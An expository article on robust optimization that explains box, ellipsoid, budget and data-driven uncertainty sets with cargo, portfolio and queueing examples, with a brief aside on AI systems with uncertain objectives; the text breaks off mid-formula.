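# Uncertainty sets in robust optimization, their cost, and what they teach about uncertain AI objectives

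## How a decision is protected against a set of possible data

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics for making good decisions when the data behind them are uncertain. An optimization problem has an objective, which is the quantity to maximize or minimize (profit, cost, travel time), and constraints, which are the conditions any acceptable decision must meet (a weight limit, a demand to satisfy). Both contain data that someone has measured, forecast or guessed. The usual practice is to treat the best estimates as exact, and the resulting problem is called the nominal problem.

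Nominal solutions can be fragile because an optimal plan tends to leave no slack in its constraints, so an error in the wrong direction violates them. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis warn in their 2008 survey, *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, that small changes in the data can make a computed solution worthless. For some constraints, even a small violation is intolerable. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give the example of a chemical plant that splits raw materials into components and then recombines them. The second stage cannot use more of a component than the first stage produced, whatever the raw material turned out to contain.

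Robust optimization swaps the single estimate for an uncertainty set, the set of data values against which the decision must hold up. The robust counterpart is the problem rewritten so that every constraint holds for all data in that set. If the nominal problem is

minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b,

where x is the decision and A, b and c are the data, then the robust counterpart is

minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b for every (A, b) in U,

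with U the uncertainty set. Most sets contain infinitely many values, so this looks like infinitely many constraints. But a constraint holds for the whole set exactly when it holds for the member of the set that is worst for it, and for many shapes a short formula gives that worst case. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, describe the result as the nominal constraint plus a positive safeguard. The shape and size of the set fix how big the safeguard is. They also advise solving the nominal problem first and stopping there if its solution already holds up well enough.

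*Selected topics in robust convex optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2007) lists the assumptions behind the basic method. Every decision is here-and-now, meaning it is fixed before the uncertain data arrive. The constraints are hard, so they must hold for all data in the set, but the decision maker guarantees nothing if the data fall outside it. The first assumption often doesn't hold in practice. For example, a warehouse can reorder next month after seeing this month's sales. A decision that can wait for some or all of the data is called a wait-and-see, or recourse, decision.

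Fixing every decision in advance can leave the robust counterpart with no solution even when every possible version of the problem has one. In an example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, one unit has to be split into x and y so that px + y ≥ 1 and x + qy ≥ 1, where p and q each lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and always add up to 2. If p and q are known, x = 1 works when p is at least 1 and y = 1 works otherwise. A split chosen beforehand must work both when p = 0.5 and when q = 0.5, and no split does.

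### The box

The oldest uncertainty set is the box. Each uncertain number gets an interval, and the set contains every combination of values from those intervals, including the one where every number is at its worst. The idea goes back to Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973), which defined acceptable decisions by containment in a set instead of by the usual fixed inequalities. In Soyster's model, the robust counterpart reduces to an ordinary linear program with every entry of the constraint matrix at its worst value. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski called this "extremely conservative".

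Suppose a planner has to load 100 crates, each estimated to weigh 10 kg, give or take 1 kg. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The estimated load is 1,000 kg. With the box, the planner has to allow for every crate weighing 11 kg, and so reserve 100 kg of capacity on top of the estimate. The load then never exceeds the allowance, provided the intervals are right.

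That protection covers an event that practically never happens. Suppose each crate independently weighs either 9 kg or 11 kg with equal probability, the widest spread the intervals allow. The chance that all 100 weigh 11 kg is then 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

### The ellipsoid

Soyster's note had few successors until the mid-1990s, when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and, separately, El Ghaoui and co-authors revived the approach using ellipsoids. An ellipsoid limits the combined size of the errors, so many numbers may be a little off, or a few may be far off, but not all can be far off together. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) showed that many standard types of problem remain solvable with such sets, at least approximately.

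For the crates, write d₁ to d₁₀₀ for the errors in kilograms. The ellipsoid of radius Ω contains all the errors with

d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₀₀² ≤ Ω².

Because all the crates have the same tolerance, this set is a ball. In the worst case, the error is Ω/10 kg on each crate, for a total of 10Ω kg. A radius Ω of about 3.03 therefore requires a reserve of about 30 kg, compared with 100 kg for the box.

Whether 30 kg is enough depends on the violation probability, the chance that a constraint fails when the real data arrive. If the errors are independent, average zero and never exceed 1 kg either way, this probability is at most exp(−Ω²/2). To see why, let d be one such error. For any positive λ, the average of exp(λd) is at most exp(λ²/2). With 100 independent errors these bounds multiply, so the chance that the total exceeds t kilograms is at most exp(50λ² − λt). This bound is smallest at λ = t/100,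 where it equals exp(−t²/200), and substituting t = 10Ω gives exp(−Ω²/2). The bound equals a tolerance ε when Ω is the square root of 2 ln(1/ε), which for 1 percent is 3.03, or 30.3 kg here.

The bound holds for every distribution that meets these conditions, so it is usually loose for any particular one. If each crate weighs exactly 9 or 11 kg, the load exceeds the 30 kg reserve about once in 1,100 trips. If the weights are uniformly distributed between 9 and 11 kg, this happens less than once in a million trips.

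The ellipsoid's advantage over the box grows with the number of crates, n. The box adds up the worst cases, so its reserve grows in proportion to n. The ellipsoid's reserve is 3.03√n kilograms, which grows at the same rate as the typical size of a sum of independent errors, because such errors partly cancel.

| Crates | Estimated load | Reserve, box | Reserve, ellipsoid (1 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
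| 9 | 90 kg | 9 kg | 9.1 kg |
| 25 | 250 kg | 25 kg | 15 kg |
| 100 | 1,000 kg | 100 kg | 30 kg |
| 400 | 4,000 kg | 400 kg | 61 kg |
| 10,000 | 100,000 kg | 10,000 kg | 303 kg |

The box requires a safety margin of 10 percent of the estimated load, however many crates there are. The ellipsoid's margin falls from 3 percent at 100 crates to 0.3 percent at 10,000. At nine crates the ellipsoid requires a slightly larger margin than the box because it extends beyond it. A ball of radius 3.03 includes a crate that is 3 kg heavier than estimated, which the intervals rule out. Practitioners therefore often use the overlap of the two sets.

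All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If the same faulty scale weighed every crate, or the same rain soaked them all, the errors would move together instead of cancelling, and a 30 kg reserve could fail half the time. Gorissen and colleagues note that when the planner knows only the intervals, the box is the only set with any probability guarantee. Justifying a smaller reserve therefore requires information about how the errors behave.

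### A set is different from a probability distribution

Stochastic programming, the older way to handle uncertain data, starts from a probability distribution over the possible values, whereas an uncertainty set only includes or excludes each value, without assigning it a probability.

The set need not contain the values that will probably occur. If each crate weighs exactly 9 or 11 kg, every possible outcome has 100 errors of size 1, so the squared errors sum to 100 and the outcome lies at distance 10 from the estimate. The ellipsoid has radius 3.03, so it contains none of the possible loads, yet the plan it produces fails less than 1 percent of the time. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski make the same point with a radius of 6 and more than 36 uncertain returns.

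This is because the constraint involves only the total weight. Outcomes far from the estimate are harmless as long as the heavy and light crates roughly balance, as they do in nearly all outcomes. A planner who insisted on a ball that contains the real outcomes would need a radius of 10 and a reserve of 100 kg, the same reserve as for the box. Gorissen and colleagues list this insistence as a mistake people make, and give the extreme example of a set that contains only the estimate. If the data are continuous, this set has no chance of containing the true values, but a constraint that holds with no slack at the estimate still holds half the time if the errors are symmetric.

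So the set is best thought of as a way to produce a safeguard of the right size. Information about the distribution can help in choosing the set, but the method can also be used without it. Sets can also be far easier to compute with than the distribution itself. Bertsimas and colleagues used 300 monthly returns to look for portfolios of ten share and bond indices that trade off expected return against the chance of losing money. Solving eight versions of the problem exactly, with the past returns as the distribution, took about 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust versions took less than ten minutes.

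### Two ways to measure the price

Protection costs something, and Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, gave the cost its name. The price of robustness is the share of the nominal objective given up for protection. Suppose a hold takes 1,000 kg and every crate earns the same fee. The nominal plan loads 100 crates. The box allows 90, a price of 10 percent. The ellipsoid allows 97, a price of 3 percent. (Bertsimas and Sim's own remedy for the box was a budget of uncertainty, a cap on how many numbers may take their worst values at once.)

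This measures the loss at the estimated data, as if the estimates were correct, but the plan was protected because they may not be. Another measure is out-of-sample performance, the average result on data that played no part in choosing the decision. By this measure, a protected plan can do better than an unprotected one. With crates of 9 or 11 kg, the unprotected plan of 100 crates is overweight 46 percent of the time. If an overweight hold brings a penalty worth ten crates' fees, that plan earns 95.4 fees on average, while the plan with 97 crates earns at least 96.9. The plan protected against the whole box carries 90 crates and earns 90 fees, which is still less than the unprotected plan earns.

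The portfolio experiment gave a similar result. On the original returns, the exact solutions beat the robust ones, though the largest improvement was only a 2 to 3 percent decrease in the chance of loss. When Bertsimas and colleagues multiplied every return by a random factor between 0.98 and 1.02, at least one robust portfolio always outperformed the exact solution. This was a single random trial, but they describe the result as typical.

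A robust plan does not always save money. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski worked through a portfolio of 150 shares in which the more promising shares were also the riskier ones. The nominal plan puts the whole dollar into the share with the highest expected return and ends the year with $1.20 on average, but half the time it loses 9 percent. Protecting against an ellipsoid of radius 1.5 leads to an equal split among the shares, which averages about $1.175 and never made less than 11 percent in 3,600 simulated years. The robust plan averaged two and a half cents less because the simulated returns came from the distribution that the estimates described, and a bad year carried no penalty. No plan can beat the nominal one on average unless the estimates are wrong or failures carry an extra cost.

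The box does worse than either in this example. Protecting against the box means putting the whole dollar into the share with the best worst case, which here also has the lowest expected return, $1.15. Spreading the money doesn't help if every share may fall at once.

### When the objective is the uncertain part

The objective can be uncertain as well as the constraints. Soyster (1974), in *A Duality Theory for Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints*, had already replaced the single objective vector with a convex set of vectors. The standard treatment adds a variable t for the guaranteed result, requires the decision to do at least as well as t under every objective in the set, and makes t as good as possible. This turns the uncertain objective into another constraint that must hold for a whole set, so no new methods are needed.

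An AI system whose designers know only that the right objective lies somewhere in a set faces the same problem as the planner with the crates. Requiring an action to score well under every candidate objective protects against a wrong guess, but the guaranteed score can only fall as the set grows, possibly until no action is guaranteed to do better than doing nothing. The size and shape chosen for the set therefore determine how useful the system can be.

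## Loading cargo when the weights are uncertain

The ellipsoid cut the crate planner's reserve from 100 kg to 30 kg, but it put a square root into the constraint. This turns a linear program, in which the objective and every constraint are weighted sums, into a harder kind of problem. The added difficulty matters most when decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to load an item. In "The Price of Robustness", published in 2004, Bertsimas and Sim looked for a set that shrinks the reserve and keeps the problem linear. One of their test cases was choosing the cargo items with the greatest total value that fit within a hold's weight limit.

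### A cap on how much can go wrong at once

Suppose item i has an estimated weight wᵢ and a tolerance δᵢ, so that its true weight lies between wᵢ − δᵢ and wᵢ + δᵢ. Let xᵢ be 1 if the planner loads the item and 0 otherwise, and let b be the weight limit. Bertsimas and Sim add one number, the budget of uncertainty Γ, which caps the total deviation when each item's deviation counts as a share of its tolerance. With Γ = 3, three items can reach their maximum weight together, or six can go halfway there. The constraint becomes

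Σ wᵢxᵢ + β(x, Γ) ≤ b,

where β is the protection function, the most extra weight that the cap permits for the loading plan x:

β(x, Γ) = the largest value of Σ δᵢxᵢzᵢ, with each zᵢ between 0 and 1 and Σ zᵢ ≤ Γ.

Here zᵢ is the amount by which item i exceeds its estimated weight, as a fraction of its tolerance. The worst pattern is easy to find because it assigns the budget to the loaded items with the largest tolerances. For three crates with tolerances of 5, 3 and 1 kg and a budget of 1.5, the first crate exceeds its estimate by the full 5 kg and the second by half of its 3 kg, so the reserve is 6.5 kg. A budget of 0 gives the nominal problem, and a budget of 3 gives the box, with a reserve of 9 kg.

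As with the ellipsoid, the load often fits even when the deviations exceed the budget, so the budget can be far smaller than the number of items.

### Turning the worst case back into a linear program

The new constraint contains a maximization, which a linear program can't handle directly. Linear-programming duality removes it. Put a price θ, in kilograms, on each unit of budget. For any pattern z that the cap permits,

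Σ δᵢxᵢzᵢ = θ Σ zᵢ + Σ (δᵢxᵢ − θ)zᵢ ≤ Γθ + Σ max(δᵢxᵢ − θ, 0).

The inequality holds because the zᵢ add up to at most Γ and none exceeds 1. Every θ ≥ 0 therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case. For the three crates, θ = 4 gives 6 + 1 = 7 kg and θ = 2 gives 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 kg. With θ = 3 the bound is 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 kg, which is exactly the worst case. By the duality theorem, there is always some θ for which the bound equals the worst case.

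Now let the solver choose θ, along with a new variable pᵢ for each item that stands in for max(δᵢxᵢ − θ, 0). The protected constraint becomes

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Γθ + Σ pᵢ ≤ b, with pᵢ ≥ δᵢxᵢ − θ, pᵢ ≥ 0 and θ ≥ 0.

The solver only needs to find a ceiling that fits under the weight limit, not the lowest one. If any ceiling fits, so does the worst case, and if the worst case fits, so does the lowest ceiling, because the two are equal. The two forms therefore accept the same loading plans. Protecting one constraint with 200 uncertain weights takes 201 extra variables and 200 extra linear inequalities, not counting the sign conditions.

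The method is even simpler when the uncertain numbers are costs in the objective and every decision is a yes or a no. Poss (2013), *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, builds on a result that Bertsimas and Sim proved in 2003. For a fixed θ, the robust problem is the nominal problem with adjusted costs, and θ only has to range over the n tolerances and zero. Solving n + 1 nominal problems and keeping the lowest-cost answer therefore solves the robust one. A planner with a fast shortest-route program can reuse it without changes. Power plant schedulers later adopted the same kind of budget for demand on the grid.

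### How large the budget has to be

Bertsimas and Sim assume that the errors are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than the tolerances. Write ηᵢ for item i's error as a share of its tolerance. The hold is overweight only if Σ δᵢxᵢηᵢ exceeds the reserve β. Rearrange this condition and divide it by the smallest deviation that the reserve covers. The result is that an overweight load requires

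γ₁η₁ + γ₂η₂ + … + γₙηₙ ≥ Γ,

where each weight γᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The items that the reserve fully covers have weight 1, and the others have smaller deviations and so weigh no more than that. The argument behind the ellipsoid's guarantee applies to this sum too, and it gives

violation probability ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n).

For 100 crates and a tolerance of 1 percent this requires Γ = 30.3, which is the same reserve as the ellipsoid's.

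A second bound is sharper. The most dangerous symmetric errors are the ones that always land at one end of their range, like a fair coin. The n errors then add up to at least Γ when at least (n + Γ)/2 of the coins come up heavy, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of that exactly. With ν = (n + Γ)/2, ⌊ν⌋ for ν rounded down and μ for the part lost in rounding, the bound is

B(n, Γ) = 2⁻ⁿ × [(1 − μ) × C(n, ⌊ν⌋) + C(n, ⌊ν⌋ + 1) + … + C(n, n)],

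where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For large n, the budget needed for 1 percent is close to 1 + 2.33√n.

| Uncertain numbers in the constraint (n) | Γ for 1 percent, exponential bound | Γ for 1 percent, binomial bound | Binomial Γ as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82 percent |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24 percent |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17 percent |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105.0 | 5 percent |

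The planner with 100 crates sets Γ = 24.3. Every crate has a tolerance of 1 kg, so the reserve is 24.3 kg, enough for 24 crates at their maximum weight and one that is 0.3 kg over its nominal weight. The box needed 100 kg and the ellipsoid 30.3 kg. If each crate weighs exactly 9 or 11 kg, the excess weight is more than this reserve on about 0.6 percent of trips. If the weights are uniform between 9 and 11 kg, that happens roughly once in 90,000 trips. In a 1,000 kg hold, the smaller reserve doesn't make room for more crates than the ellipsoid does. The planner still loads 97, because 98 crates would need 980 kg plus about 24 kg of reserve.

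The budget beats the ellipsoid here only because the tolerances are equal. Suppose that 25 of the crates had a tolerance of 4 kg and the other 75 had a tolerance of 1 kg. The budget would go almost entirely to the 25 crates with the larger tolerance, for a reserve of about 97 kg, while an ellipsoid scaled to the tolerances would need about 66 kg for the same 1 percent risk. The box would need 175 kg. The budget limits how many weights can deviate without accounting for how unequal their tolerances are, so its guarantee becomes looser when a few large tolerances dominate.

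### The cargo experiment

Bertsimas and Sim generated 200 items, with weights between 20 and 29 units and values between 16 and 77, to load into a hold with a capacity of 4,000 units. Each true weight could differ from its estimate by up to 10 percent. The best load chosen without allowing for these errors was worth 5,592. If the estimated weight of such a load equals the hold's capacity and the errors are symmetric, the load is overweight about half the time.

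Full protection, which uses the box set, reduced the value by 5.5 percent, to 5,283. This loss is smaller than the 10 percent error in the weights. Allowing for every item to be 10 percent heavier uses up one eleventh of the hold's capacity, or about 9 percent. The planner gives up that capacity by leaving out the items worth least per unit of weight, so the value falls by a smaller percentage than the capacity does.

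Partial protection sacrificed much less cargo value than full protection. With Γ = 36.8, the value is 1.54 percent below the optimum for nominal weights, and the binomial bound puts the violation probability at no more than 0.57 percent. The true probability depends on how the errors are distributed within their ranges. Since no item's tolerance exceeds 2.9, the reserve is at most 107 units, compared with about 364 for the box.

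A planner may find it easier to choose an acceptable loss than an acceptable risk. RSOME's *Robust/Robustness Knapsack*, a worked example for a robust optimization software package, compares Bertsimas and Sim's model with an alternative that Long, Sim and Zhou proposed in 2019, in which the planner fixes the total value the load must reach. The solver then looks for the load with the smallest k such that its excess weight never exceeds k times the total deviation, again counted in shares of tolerance. The planner no longer needs to choose Γ, but has to know what value is good enough.

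### A program where the budget saves little

Bertsimas and Sim also tested PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. They assumed errors of up to 2 percent in the coefficients that looked like measurements. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11 percent, and partial protection reduced this loss only slightly unless the planner accepted a high chance of violating a constraint. They attributed this to the small number of uncertain coefficients, at most 29 in any constraint, which leaves few errors to cancel each other.

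Constraint 372 of PILOT4 shows how this happens. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) print it in *Robust Optimization* along with the unprotected solution. It has 27 uncertain coefficients, so a 1 percent guarantee requires a budget of about 13. But only seven of those coefficients multiply variables that are nonzero in the solution, so a budget of 13 covers all seven and gives the same reserve as the box at this solution. Even a budget of 1 would reserve more than half as much as the box, because a single term accounts for most of the total.

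The same constraint explains why the unprotected solution is so fragile. It subtracts about 104,935 units from about 104,958 and requires the difference to be at least 23.4. The solution meets this with nothing to spare. An error of 0.1 percent in the uncertain coefficients can shift the difference by 104.9 units, a shortfall of about 450 percent of the requirement. This worst case is unlikely, but ordinary errors do harm too. When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1 percent, the constraint failed half the time, and 18 percent of the time it fell short by more than 150 percent of the requirement. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, print 0.01 percent beside the same figures, but the arithmetic matches 0.1 percent.)

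PILOT4 was an extreme case in a study of 90 NETLIB problems. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated a coefficient as exact if it appeared in an equality constraint or was a simple fraction with a denominator up to 100, and they treated the rest as uncertain. With random errors of 0.01 percent, the unprotected solutions of 13 problems violated some constraint by more than 50 percent of its right-hand side.

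Against errors of 0.1 percent, the robust solutions never lost more than 1 percent of the objective, and the box and the ellipsoid gave fairly close results. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) conclude in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* that the robust solutions "nearly lose nothing in optimality".

Bertsimas and Sim report a larger loss in the objective, 7.11 percent, but they assumed errors 20 times as large. Roos and den Hertog (2017), in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, tested a selection of NETLIB problems at several error levels and found that the gap between robust and nominal objectives grew in proportion to the errors. By that rule, a loss of 7.11 percent at 2 percent errors corresponds to about 0.36 percent at 0.1 percent errors, well within Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's limit. At 1 percent errors, Roos and den Hertog found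 that some robust solutions worsened the objective by up to 10 percent. Of the 49 problems in which they treated constraint coefficients as uncertain, five had no robust solution at that level. Whether protection worsens the objective only slightly therefore depends on how accurate the data are, which NETLIB doesn't record.

Ben-Tal and colleagues raise a different doubt about any probabilistic guarantee. PILOT4 describes one particular system whose coefficients are fixed but unknown. An analyst may know intervals that contain the true values, but has no obvious way to assign them a distribution. A cargo planner who loads a hold every day is in a better position, because a 1 percent failure rate means about one overweight load in a hundred.

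### When errors share a cause

The binomial bound fails if the errors are correlated. Bertsimas and Sim therefore apply the budget to the causes of the errors. Each uncertain weight is its estimate plus a sum of contributions from a few independent sources, and Γ caps how many sources can be at their worst at once. The extra weight from one source is the sum of its effects on all the loaded items, and the problem remains linear.

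Suppose several scales weigh the 100 crates, and each scale may misread all its crates by up to 1 kg in the same direction. With 25 scales weighing four crates each, a 1 percent guarantee needs a budget of about 12.6 scales, or a reserve of about 50 kg. With ten scales, the reserve is about 82 kg. With four scales, the reserve must be the full 100 kg, because if each scale is equally likely to be off by 1 kg in either direction, all four read light one time in 16. The reserve depends on the number of independent sources of error, so the planner has to identify them before choosing Γ. Treating the crates as independent would give a reserve of 24.3 kg in all three cases.

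### Budgets across several constraints

The guarantee covers one constraint at a time. If a plan has 100 constraints, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be much higher. Keeping that chance below 1 percent without knowing how the failures are related requires a limit of 0.01 percent per constraint. For a constraint with 100 uncertain numbers, this raises the budget from 24.3 to about 38.

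A budget can also have no effect when the uncertain numbers are spread over different constraints. Suppose ten depots must each stock enough for an uncertain demand, and at most two demands will be high. The robust counterpart enforces each depot's constraint separately, and the set contains a case in which that depot's demand is high. So every depot stocks for its own worst case, as it would with the box. Roos and den Hertog point out this flaw and propose a single limit on the total expected shortfall across all constraints. They compute this shortfall for the least favourable distribution with a given range, mean and average deviation, and they still require the plan to work at the estimated data.

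They tested the idea on 61 NETLIB problems with 1 percent errors in the right-hand sides. In 47 of them, accepting a 1 percent worse objective removed more than 90 percent of the expected shortfall. The last part of the protection often worsens the objective the most, and their method lets the planner skip it. The planner then has no guarantee that every constraint holds throughout the uncertainty set, which would be unacceptable for a hold with a strict weight limit.

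### Budgets that change with the plan

The probability bounds depend on how many uncertain numbers affect the plan, but the standard method sets the budget Γ from all n of them before the plan is chosen. This makes it too cautious when a plan uses only a few. For example, in a road network with 10,000 segments, each with an uncertain travel time, a 1 percent guarantee based on n = 10,000 gives a budget of about 234. For a route with 50 segments, the method then assumes the worst delay on every one. A budget based on those 50 segments would be about 17.

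Poss therefore replaces the fixed budget with a function of the plan. In the simplest version, the budget for a plan with k items is √(2k ln(1/ε)), where ε is the accepted violation probability. The guarantee is unchanged because the bound applies to whichever plan the solver chooses. The best plan is at least as good as before, since the new budget is never larger than the old one.

The square root makes the problem harder to solve, so Poss first solves it with the fixed budget and then replaces the square-root curve with a straight line that approximates it at that solution. With a straight-line budget, solving n + 1 nominal problems is again enough. On shortest-path and network-design problems with hundreds of variables, the variable budget cut total costs by from less than 1 percent to 40 percent. On cargo problems like Bertsimas and Sim's, Poss reports that it cut the price of robustness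 by 18 percent on average, with little extra computing time. The gain is smaller there because a good load uses most of the items. A hold of 4,000 units fits about 160 of the 200 items at average weight, so the budget for a 1 percent guarantee falls only from 33.9 to about 30.

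## Building the set from data on returns and waiting times

The guarantees for the ellipsoid and the budget depend on what the planner assumes about the errors, such as how large they can get and whether they are independent. An investor with 500 past returns, or a manager with a log of service times, has evidence about these assumptions. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2013) constructs the set from such records using statistical hypothesis tests, which reject a claim about a distribution when the observed data fit it too poorly.

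### From a test to a set

The planner picks two tolerances, the accepted violation probability ε and the accepted chance α that the past data are misleading.

The construction starts by collecting every distribution that the test does not reject. Statisticians call this collection a confidence region. A valid test rejects a true claim with probability at most α, so the region contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

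The planner next considers weighted sums v·u of the uncertain numbers u, such as the loss on a portfolio. Under any one distribution, the sum has a (1 − ε) quantile, the lowest level that it exceeds with probability at most ε. The planner sets g(v) to the highest such quantile over all distributions in the confidence region, or to an upper bound on it that is easier to compute.

Finally, the planner defines U as the set of all points u for which v·u ≤ g(v) in every direction v. If g is convex and scales with v (doubling v doubles g), the worst case of v·u over U is exactly g(v). Requiring a constraint to hold throughout U therefore enforces the safeguard from the second step.

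### A test of the mean and the covariance

One of their sets comes from a test of the claim that the data come from a distribution with a given mean and covariance matrix. The test rejects the claim if the sample mean μ̂ is more than r₁ from the claimed mean, or if the sample covariance Σ̂ is more than r₂ from the claimed covariance. The confidence region therefore contains all distributions whose mean and covariance are within those distances of μ̂ and Σ̂.

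For weights v of length ‖v‖, the mean of v·u is then at most μ̂·v + r₁‖v‖, and its variance is at most vᵀ(Σ̂ + r₂I)v, where I is the identity matrix. What remains is to find how far a quantity can exceed its mean with probability ε when only its variance s² is known. Let X be the deviation from the mean. For any a > 0, X ≥ t implies (X + a)² ≥ (t + a)², so the chance of this is at most (s² + a²)/(t + a)². At a = s²/t the bound equals s²/(s² + t²), and setting that equal to ε gives t = s√(1/ε − 1). Hence

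g(v) = μ̂·v + r₁‖v‖ + √(1/ε − 1) × √(vᵀ(Σ̂ + r₂I)v).

Calafiore and El Ghaoui had studied this worst case in 2006, and their results imply that the formula is exact. The set that matches it is

U = { μ̂ + y + Cᵀw : ‖y‖ ≤ r₁, ‖w‖ ≤ √(1/ε − 1) }, with CᵀC = Σ̂ + r₂I.

This is an ellipsoid around the sample mean, widened by r₁ on all sides.

The thresholds r₁ and r₂ shrink as data accumulate. An older formula by Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini gives thresholds that are valid for any distribution whose values all lie within a known distance of the origin, but these thresholds are very large. Bertsimas and colleagues instead use the bootstrap. They resample the data 10,000 times with replacement, measure how far the mean and covariance of each resample are from those of the original sample, and set thresholds that only a small share of the resamples exceed.

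They compared the two for a pair of independent standard normal quantities, cut off at distance 9.2 from the origin, with α at 10 percent. If the sample mean and covariance match the true ones and ε is also 10 percent, U is a disc of radius r₁ + 3√(1 + r₂).

| Observations | r₁, bootstrap | r₂, bootstrap | Radius of U, bootstrap | Radius of U, older formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.382 | 0.585 | 4.16 | not valid |
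| 100 | 0.262 | 0.427 | 3.85 | 30.0 |
| 500 | 0.105 | 0.157 | 3.33 | 19.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 3.04 | 6.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 3.03 | 5.6 |

With 500 observations, the older formula gives a set more than twice as wide as the region where the data can fall, so the planner would do better to ignore the data. The bootstrap radius is already close to its limit of 3. It can't go below 3 because the test uses only the mean and covariance, so g(v) has to cover the worst distribution that shares them. If the planner knew the data were normal, a radius of 1.28 would be enough.

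### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − α, the past data produce a set for which any decision that satisfies a constraint at every point in the set will also satisfy it on new data with probability at least 1 − ε. If α and ε are both 10 percent, the overall chance that the constraint fails on a new draw is at most 10 percent plus 10 percent of the remaining 90, or 19 percent.

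The guarantee holds for any number of observations if the past observations are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones, any assumptions behind the test are true, and the constraint is concave in the uncertain data, as every linear constraint is. However, bootstrap thresholds are only approximately valid, and the approximation needs a reasonably large sample. Bertsimas and colleagues note that statisticians use bootstrap thresholds with as few as 100 observations.

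The guarantee covers all decisions at once, so the solver can search for the best one. It can fail if the planner solves the problem with several sets and keeps the one with the best objective value, because that favours sets that came out too small by chance. Intersecting two valid sets can also break it, since the overlap may not reach the quantile in some direction. To choose among sets, Bertsimas and colleagues build each one on half of the data and compare the resulting decisions on the other half. When data are scarce, they use cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part, although they can't prove that the guarantee still holds.

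### Why the set can miss most of the data

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that a closed, bounded, convex set gives the guarantee for all linear constraints exactly when, in every direction, its worst case is at least the (1 − ε) quantile. The crate planner's ellipsoid could therefore work even though it contained no possible load.

If the quantities are independent standard normals and ε is 10 percent, the 90 percent quantile is 1.28 from the centre in every direction, so a ball of radius 1.28 is enough however many quantities there are. The share of the data inside the ball falls quickly as the number of quantities rises.

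| Uncertain quantities | Radius that protects a linear constraint | Share of data inside that ball | Radius that contains 90 percent of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28 | 56 percent | 2.15 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.16 percent | 4.00 |
| 100 | 1.28 | practically none | 10.9 |

With ten quantities, a sample of 500 observations would have none inside the ball about 45 percent of the time, yet the ball would still give exactly the right protection.

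### The portfolio experiment

Bertsimas and colleagues tested their sets on ten simulated assets with independent returns, each with an average return of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percent. The assets differ only in skew. The first gains 0.91 percent with probability 6/11 and otherwise loses 1.10 percent. The tenth gains 0.22 percent with probability 21/22 and otherwise loses 4.58 percent.

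For each set, they chose the portfolio with the best worst-case return, using 500 simulated observations and setting both tolerances at 10 percent. They then used the true distribution to compute the return that each portfolio falls below 10 percent of the time. The sets included a box built from each asset's record separately, the mean-and-covariance set, and a set from a convex-ordering test, which also picks up skew. For comparison, they ran a method by Calafiore and Monastero that works on the sampled returns without an uncertainty set.

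| Method | Guaranteed return (percent) | True return, same sample | Average true return, 100 samples of 500 | Average true return, 100 samples of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −1.095 | −1.095 | −1.095 | −1.095 |
| Mean and covariance | −1.125 | −0.416 | −0.397 | −0.396 |
| Convex ordering | −0.699 | −0.373 | −0.411 | −0.411 |
| Sampled returns, no set | −0.653 | −0.425 | −0.539 | −0.451 |

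As with the 150 shares, the box puts the whole portfolio into a single asset, here the first, whose worst possible loss is the smallest. The assets all have the same mean and variance, so the mean-and-covariance set can't distinguish between them and leads to a nearly equal split, the usual benchmark in portfolio research. The convex-ordering set shifts some money away from the most skewed assets. Bertsimas and colleagues write that it did noticeably better with 2,000 observations, but its average is the same at both sample sizes.

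The guarantees are loose. The mean-and-covariance set guaranteed a loss of at most 1.125 percent for a portfolio whose true figure was 0.416 percent. Even with the mean and covariance known exactly, the formula would give 0.95 percent for an equal split, because it allows for the worst distribution with that mean and covariance.

In one case, a smaller set did worse. Bertsimas and colleagues cut the mean-and-covariance set down to the returns that can actually occur, and the portfolio moved entirely into the first asset. The guaranteed maximum loss fell from 1.125 to 1.095 percent, but the true figure rose from 0.416 to 1.095 percent. They conclude that the size of a set alone can't predict its performance.

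### The waiting-time experiment

The second experiment bounds how long a customer waits for a single server. For each earlier customer j, the backlog is the total service time of customers j to n − 1, minus the time between the arrivals of customers j and n. The nth customer's wait is the largest of these backlogs, or zero if none is positive.

Each backlog is a weighted sum of uncertain numbers, so a set can bound it. Bertsimas and colleagues used a set for independent quantities, which gives a run of k customers the bound

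(mₛ − mₐ)k + √(2 ln(1/εₖ) × (σₛ² + σₐ²) × k).

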